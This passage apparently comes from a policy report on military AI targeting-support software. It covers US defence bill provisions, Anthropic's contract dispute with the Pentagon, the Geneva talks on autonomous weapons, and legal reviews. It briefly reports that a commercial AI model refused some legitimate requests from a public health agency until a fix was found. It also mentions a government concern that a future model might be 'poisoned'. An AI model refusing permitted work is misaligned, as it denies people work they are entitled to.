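Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's bill is the proposal that most directly addresses the software in this report's cases. According to the summary in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, it would make the Pentagon update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover any AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the proposal lists "target development, weaponeering, or engagement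 recommendation" among the uses it is meant to cover. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

The Senate committee's bill would write more of the requirements into law. The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems would have to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase that Senator Mark Kelly promoted (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The requirement on judgment makes a small but important change to the existing standard, because Directive 3000.09 requires only that a system's design allow people to exercise judgment, whereas the Senate's wording requires them to do so.

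| | House committee's bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Autonomous weapons, and AI that supports or recommends decisions on force | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human role | The Pentagon sets requirements for human involvement | Appropriate judgment, supervision, and means to intervene or stop |
| Records | The Pentagon sets requirements for "auditability" | Systems keep records of target-selection data and logic |
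| Failures | A programme to report and track AI incidents | A store of data on failures and near misses |
| Progress | Committee approved it on 5 June; the House passed its bill 216–212 in July | Committee approved it 18–9 on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate |

The vote counts are from Williams (2026), *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, and Breaking Defense (2026), *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. The Senate committee's bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and it generally encourages the Pentagon to use more AI.

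The House committee's version covers recommendation software by name but leaves the Pentagon to decide what the rules require. The Senate committee's version is more specific, but several of its requirements, such as fail-safes and manual control, are suited to a machine that acts by itself and add little for a ranked list, which an officer can already ignore. Its requirement to keep records of how a system selected a target would be far more useful, because an investigator could see what the recommendation was based on. Neither version sets a minimum review time or limits how many targets one person may approve.

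Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the act on 8 December. Negotiators can keep, change or drop the committees' proposals, and the act takes effect only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The wording above therefore shows what each committee wanted in the summer and is not yet binding.

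### Are the existing duties enough?

The case against new rules is that commanders are already responsible for every strike. They must verify the target, weigh the harm and obey their rules of engagement, whether the target came from an analyst, an informant or a program. A special approval process for software could also delay improvements that protect civilians. Palantir added checks on old intelligence to Maven after Minab, and a months-long review would have delayed those checks while officers were still choosing targets.

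Software changes much faster than the missiles that the directive's drafters had in mind. If a supplier updates a platform every two weeks and each approval takes two months, officers will always be using a version about four updates old. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this kind of software "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that the government would be slow to loosen restrictions as the AI improved.

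Those who want new rules reply that a duty on the commander does not bind the people who decide what the commander sees. If the law never mentions the software that recommends targets, the supplier and the buyer decide whether the screen shows the age of the evidence, whether the ranking considers civilians and how many approvals a target needs. Palantir says it is not responsible for spotting faulty intelligence, yet what a commander can feasibly check depends partly on that screen. Clark adds that traditional planning had built-in checks because it involved many people with different expertise, and that it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system weighs the same factors.

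The second position seems stronger, at least for rules about design. The objection about delay is strongest against rules that take time during a strike or require approval of every update. A requirement to display dates and keep a review log takes money and effort when a company builds the system, but it may save reviewers time afterwards. It would also let investigators establish what the commander knew, which would make the commander's existing accountability easier to enforce.

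Such a rule would still have to be enforced. The House committee wants "rapid revalidation" of systems after changes, which is a sensible response to frequent updates but requires testers. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work under realistic conditions. Liang reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

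## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can try to use a contract to impose limits that the law does not contain. Anthropic told the Pentagon it could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected both limits, and in March 2026 it formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about the designation. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered software that helps a person choose targets.

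### From partner to "supply chain risk"

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir in November 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always contained the two prohibitions.

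In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth's order of 9 January made "any lawful use" a standard term in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

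Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

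The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

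### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one designation rested on a military procurement statute and the other on a 2018 statute about the federal supply chain. Lin was considering the challenge to the first designation, and the challenge to the second went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

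Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The military procurement statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government relied instead on the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned anything of the kind. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, without giving it a chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

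The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, reasoning that the financial risk to one company mattered less than the harm of having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

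The unreliability of language models therefore helped both sides. Anthropic gave it as a reason to withhold Claude from autonomous weapons, and at the hearing two judges treated it as a reason the Pentagon might want to exclude Claude altogether. The second argument has an obvious weakness, because the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its type. The remaining reason for excluding Claude was the Pentagon's loss of trust in the company. The appeals court was willing to leave that judgment largely to the defence secretary, while Lin wanted evidence for it.

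On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

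In early December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 statute, while Lin's ruling against the wider ban on agencies and contractors still stood. The administration was divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by the commerce secretary. Other parts of the government had been discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, since April.

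### What Anthropic's limits left out

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses with "two narrow exceptions", one of which was "fully autonomous weapons". If Claude ranks a list of targets and an officer approves each one, even in only a few seconds, a person has made the decision, so on the ordinary reading this exception does not apply.

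The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. Hengesbaugh wrote in *Thought for the week* in March that the Pentagon was apparently using Claude in Iran and had used it earlier in Venezuela. Claude was by then part of the Maven Smart System. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. That description is consistent with Anthropic's terms. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits in full, its staff could have reviewed the first day's targets, including the school in Minab, in the same way.

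This makes Anthropic's position on weapons look incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them are wrong, and hurried reviewers catch one error in five. The force would strike 40 wrong targets with human review and 50 without it. If Claude is too unreliable to use without review, it is hard to see why it is reliable enough to use with review that prevents so few of the wrong strikes. The argument holds whenever reviewers catch few errors, and Anthropic had no way of knowing how many they caught.

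The company could reply that it had to set a limit somewhere, and that it is much easier to define whether a person approved a strike than whether they did so carefully. Requiring a human decision also means that somebody can be held responsible. If the review were good, the two uses would differ greatly. A model that proposes targets influences the decision far more directly than a map or radio does, though suppliers of maps and radios do not ask how carefully officers use them either.

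### What a contract on decision support would have to say

To make human approval meaningful, a supplier would need contract terms about the review itself. This table lists hypothetical terms, each related to one of the four tests of control.

| Possible term | Test | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Every target the model proposes shows its sources and their dates | Knowledge | The design of the screen |
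| No reviewer handles more than an agreed number of targets per shift | Time | Approval times and staff rosters |
| A reviewer can put a target on hold, and only a named senior officer can release it | Power to refuse | Records of holds and releases |
| The system logs what each reviewer opened before approving | Traceable responsibility | The review log |

The military or Palantir would hold all this evidence. Anthropic supplies only the model, and Palantir and other partners accept its usage policy when they offer Claude to the Pentagon. A contract on decision support would therefore have to bind both the company that designs the screen and the one that trains the model. It would also need an exception for urgent threats.

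### Could a supplier check?

Anthropic could not check compliance even with the two limits it had. Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov gives them.

Access to the prompts would not solve the problem for decision support. A request to rank forty sites by importance looks the same whether an analyst will spend an hour on each or an officer will approve them all together. Anthropic also could not reliably train Claude to refuse the second kind of request, because the model cannot observe what happens after it answers. Built-in refusals are also sometimes mistaken. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. A similar mistake during a battle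 could lead to deaths.

An independent auditor with a security clearance would have a better chance of detecting breaches, and would not have to examine every strike. If 1 per cent of approvals broke the contract, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A sample of that size is a little over 2 per cent of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days. The auditor could tell the supplier whether the military had kept to the terms without revealing any target. But the audit would work only if the logs were kept honestly, and a single breach in a sample would not show how serious the problem was.

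The supplier would also need a remedy for a breach. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, so it could only withhold the next version, end the contract or go to court. Even asking questions can cause conflict. In his memo, Michael complained, among other things, that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later said he was referring to a comment an unnamed executive had made to another contractor. The record does not show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. If the contract had provided for an audit from the start, such a question would have been routine.

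### What "any lawful use" leaves to the buyer

Other suppliers accepted broader terms. Google's 2026 agreement on its Gemini models allows their use for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei runs a competitor and was writing in anger, so his memo is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. A technical safeguard can be stronger than a promise if the supplier controls it. For target review, however, it would have the same limitation as Claude's monitoring, because it would cover the request to the model but not the officer's decision.

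An "any lawful use" clause still excludes war crimes, but it adds nothing to commanders' existing duties or to the few rules on software that only recommends targets. It also gives the supplier no say if the rules change. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Unless the contract specifies which version of the policy applies, a use that the Pentagon forbids at signing may be allowed a year later.

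Suppliers also have a strong financial reason to agree. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, refusal would have put at risk at least twenty times the agreement's average annual value. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, but trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

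### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither chose Amodei. If each supplier set its own limits, an officer using a platform with several models might face different rules for each, written by companies in private. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy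 Institute, supports the government in the dispute.

This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, but it does not justify forbidding every military contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal was hardly a veto. A refusal would come closer to a veto if only one company could supply a capability the military needed.

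The supplier's case is strongest on reliability. The people who train and test a model know more than the buyer about where it fails, just as an aircraft manufacturer knows what load a wing can bear. In January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that knows its product is unfit for a purpose should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for that use. But this argument covers only part of what Anthropic wanted. Its objection to mass surveillance was also about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and better software would not remove that objection. A company may refuse to take part for moral reasons, as individuals do, but its expertise in AI gives its moral views no special authority.

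Critics of both sides can argue that such limits belong in law. A company can drop its limits when its management or finances change, as Google did with its commitment not to build AI for weapons. The buyer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours. Private terms may still be useful while Congress is deciding, because they can be ready sooner and draw on what the supplier has learned from testing. They might serve as a draft for legislation. But a requirement to show reviewers how old the evidence is would protect civilians far better in a statute than in a contract, because it would apply to every supplier and the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching.

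## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

A national statute binds only one country's armed forces and suppliers. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than a decade, but those talks concern autonomous weapons, not software that recommends targets. On 21 November 2026, the governments agreed to draw up the rules within two years, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. Separate declarations and UN resolutions cover decision support, but all are voluntary.

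### The Geneva talks and the November decision

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to regulate, such as incendiary weapons, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol.

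The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", a word that could mean a treaty or a voluntary code. This took 30 days of formal meetings over three years, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, and a review conference in November had to decide what to do with them.

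Governments came to the talks with very different plans. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which draws on the conference's final document.

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
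| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts will write the instrument, starting on 1 March 2027, and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument, although the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts have only 20 days to write the whole text, and they too must work by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028. The conference could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure.

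The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners called the outcome a "watered-down mandate" and that the UN's disarmament chief said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

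### What governments want

Most governments support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such states. More than 70 were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, whose forces use Maven, and Israel, whose forces use the Gospel and Lavender, voted against, as did Russia, North Korea and Belarus. China was among nine that abstained.

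The United States argued in a working paper that states could apply a non-binding document at once and revise it as technology changes. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It considers human control important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose its form. China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed a ban that would leave most autonomous weapons legal, because it would cover only weapons with a set of extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch.

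European governments disagree about whether to negotiate a binding instrument. Austria said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Switzerland wants a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments. France could accept negotiations but was willing to compromise. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support but did not call for a treaty. Türkiye opposes any step towards a binding instrument, and recorded its view that human control does not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

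The states of the global South are also divided. Brazil, Mexico and Panama proposed immediate negotiations, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument. South Africa wanted negotiations too, but only within the convention, saying that rival forums would deepen divisions. In a security argument recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh said that states give up weapons when that makes them safer, and that delay lets technology overtake what they have already agreed. India asked for more time to deliberate, saying that states face different security situations and that rules should not hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology.

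### What the experts agreed about human control

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the words "meaningful human control". It says states should ensure this judgement and control by keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limiting its types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and making sure that people can deactivate it in time. Other provisions cover testing, training, automation bias, understandable screens and the investigation of incidents.

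These provisions partly cover three of the four tests of control. Training and readable screens help with knowledge, deactivation lets people stop the weapon, and a clause that responsibility cannot pass to machines supports traceability. But the draft does not address how long a person needs to examine a target.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected to the central phrase on the grounds that existing law contains no such requirement and that states interpret the words differently. It preferred to spell out what the law already requires. The objection has some force, since governments could all agree to the phrase and then apply it as they liked. The concrete measures listed under the phrase reduce that risk, but several were dropped.

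The September text keeps the chain of command, the limits on scale, and the measures on biased data and automation bias. Under it, states should be able to stop a weapon where feasible. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France listed other subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The American delegate, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance.

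The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for more in August. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but proposed two additions:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people
- a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

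The ICRC's reason for the second is that other objects can change their status. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one after they get off. The paper concerns only weapons, but the same reasoning applies to decision support. The school building in Minab, for instance, had once been military. A force that adopted the ICRC's distinction for its target lists would require the most recent checks for buildings that are military only because of who uses them.

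### Does the definition cover decision support?

The June 2026 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Sari (2026) quotes the full wording in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The version adopted in September is similar, but excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack determine both the timing and the specific target or group of targets.

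Software that only recommends targets does not meet this definition because it does not include a weapon. It also does not engage targets, and a person intervenes before anyone fires. The Gospel and Lavender are outside the definition, as is the Maven Smart System when staff use it to build a target list. The strike on the school in Minab would also be outside it, since people had approved the building as a target before the missiles were launched.

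According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the experts before they adopted the definition that he understood it to depend on what a system is capable of doing. A force might connect the software directly to a launcher, with an "approve" button between them. If the force can switch the button off, the system can attack by itself, so on this reading the definition arguably covers it even while the button is on. If nobody can bypass the button, the definition does not cover the system, whether the officer studies each target for an hour or presses the button every time a light comes on. The person in Article 36's fire-button example would be enough to take the weapon outside the rules.

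The exclusion for targets that people choose leaves another gap. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A category like "launchers" does not count if the system decides which objects belong to it. This limit is useful, but it does not settle whether an officer who approves 40 machine-generated targets with one click has determined the group. A government could argue that the click proves it, while a critic would reply that the software determined the group and the officer only agreed. The chair's explanation does not require the officer to have looked at the evidence for each target.

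Bangladesh tried to narrow this gap by changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because a person's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates after the target is chosen. Assessments stored in databases also become less reliable with time, and can be years old by the time a weapon is loaded.

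### Should a treaty cover recommendation software?

The argument for a wider scope is that the present one gives armed forces a reason to keep a human approval step in name only. Suppose two forces use the same software to find the same thousand targets. The treaty covers the first, which lets its weapons attack automatically, but not the second, which has an officer accept every recommendation within seconds. If the officer almost never stops a strike, civilians face nearly the same danger from both forces, but only the first has to test its system, limit its area of operation and guard against automation bias.

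The history of the talks supports the case against a wider scope. One of the most debated questions at the week-long session in September 2025 was whether the definition should include the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later, with less than 30 hours of the mandate left, delegations were still arguing about where to put the word "specific". Recommendation software would be much harder to define, because it ranges from a map with a search function to a language model that ranks targets. Large armies already depend on it and keep its workings secret. Türkiye insisted that even the rules on weapons must not require anyone to share source code or training data. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors might establish from a captured drone whether it can attack by itself but cannot tell from a bomb crater how long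 an officer looked at a screen.

There is also a reason in principle to treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software separately. Sari points out that an autonomous weapon, unlike the software, applies force itself and so comes under the law on weapons. When a person sends a weapon against a target chosen in advance, the law requires that person to verify the target before the attack. When a weapon searches for its own target, Sari argues, the person cannot finish verifying it at launch, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will strike. Rules about where a weapon may operate and how to deactivate it address this problem, but they would do little to help an officer working from an outdated target record.

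The case against widening the scope seems stronger for the text due in 2028. Under a consensus rule, adding intelligence software would give reluctant states another reason to refuse, which might leave both kinds of system without rules. But the experts could still address nominal approval within the present definition by specifying that people have determined a target only if they were able to examine the evidence for it and reject it. This would cover the launcher whose operator presses a button perfunctorily, without covering every headquarters computer. The United States might object that this was also a new legal standard, and the definition would still exclude a list that staff pass by hand to a separate air force.

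### The agreements that do reach decision support

Governments have found it easier to discuss military AI as a whole when the result is voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit and revised it with other states later that year. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2024.

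| Agreement | What it asks | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity | About 60 states, including the US and China |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training and designs that defence staff can audit | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, without Russia or China |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including judgment and control over force | About 60 states, including the US but not China |
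| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | An exchange of views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons | 159 for, 2 against (Russia and North Korea) |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing | 35 of the 85 states present, without the US or China |

None of these agreements sets up a body to check whether governments do what they endorsed. In its resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and a follow-up in 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva. That process produces reports and meetings but places no duties on governments. Under the REAIM documents, each state judges its own conduct.

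The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing the problems in Gaza and Minab. It covers military AI in general, and under it states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and avoid automation bias. Such training might have corrected the belief of some Centcom staff that Maven would flag old intelligence. A system's data sources, design and documentation should also be open to audit, but only by a state's own defence personnel. A command could meet that commitment and still have no record of whether AI contributed to a particular strike. Centcom said it had no such record for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

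Voluntary texts still give officials an agreed list of questions to ask suppliers, and officers from different countries can compare their answers. India suggested a similar exchange for the Geneva talks, in a forum where states could describe how they apply the agreed elements at home. However, support for voluntary texts can disappear when a government changes its mind. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents but not the third, and it did not have to withdraw from anything.

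### Reviewing the software before use

In a 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support. They recommended, among other measures, a legal review of decision-support software before armed forces use it. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that does not itself fire a weapon. The better argument for including it is that software that selects what a commander sees can change how a force attacks as much as a new missile can.

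Reviewing every program in a headquarters would be unmanageable. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests borrowing from the review of cyber weapons, where lawyers have already had to decide which tools to review and when a changing tool needs another review. For targeting software, it would be sensible to review any function that proposes targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm. Under the December draft, states should similarly review changes to weapons that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. By that standard, adding a language model that ranks targets would require a new review, but adding a faster map would not.

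SIPRI presented a report on military procurement at a side event during the March 2026 session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement in its notice of the event as the stage at which buyers carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. An army has the most influence over a program before paying for it, and could refuse at that stage to buy a system whose screen hides how old the evidence is.

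In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC argued that forces using AI to inform decisions might have to work at human speed so that people can still make the judgments the law requires of them. A reviewer could apply this by asking how many recommendations each officer will receive per shift.

Such reviews have limits. Each state conducts its own, usually in secret, and Türkiye stressed in September that it would do so only according to its own legal obligations. A lawyer cannot approve recommendation software by examining the code alone, because using the same ranked list may be lawful when analysts check each entry against new images but reckless when an officer has 20 seconds to decide. The review would have to cover the procedure and staffing as well as the software, and a commander who later halved the staff or doubled the number of targets would need a new review.
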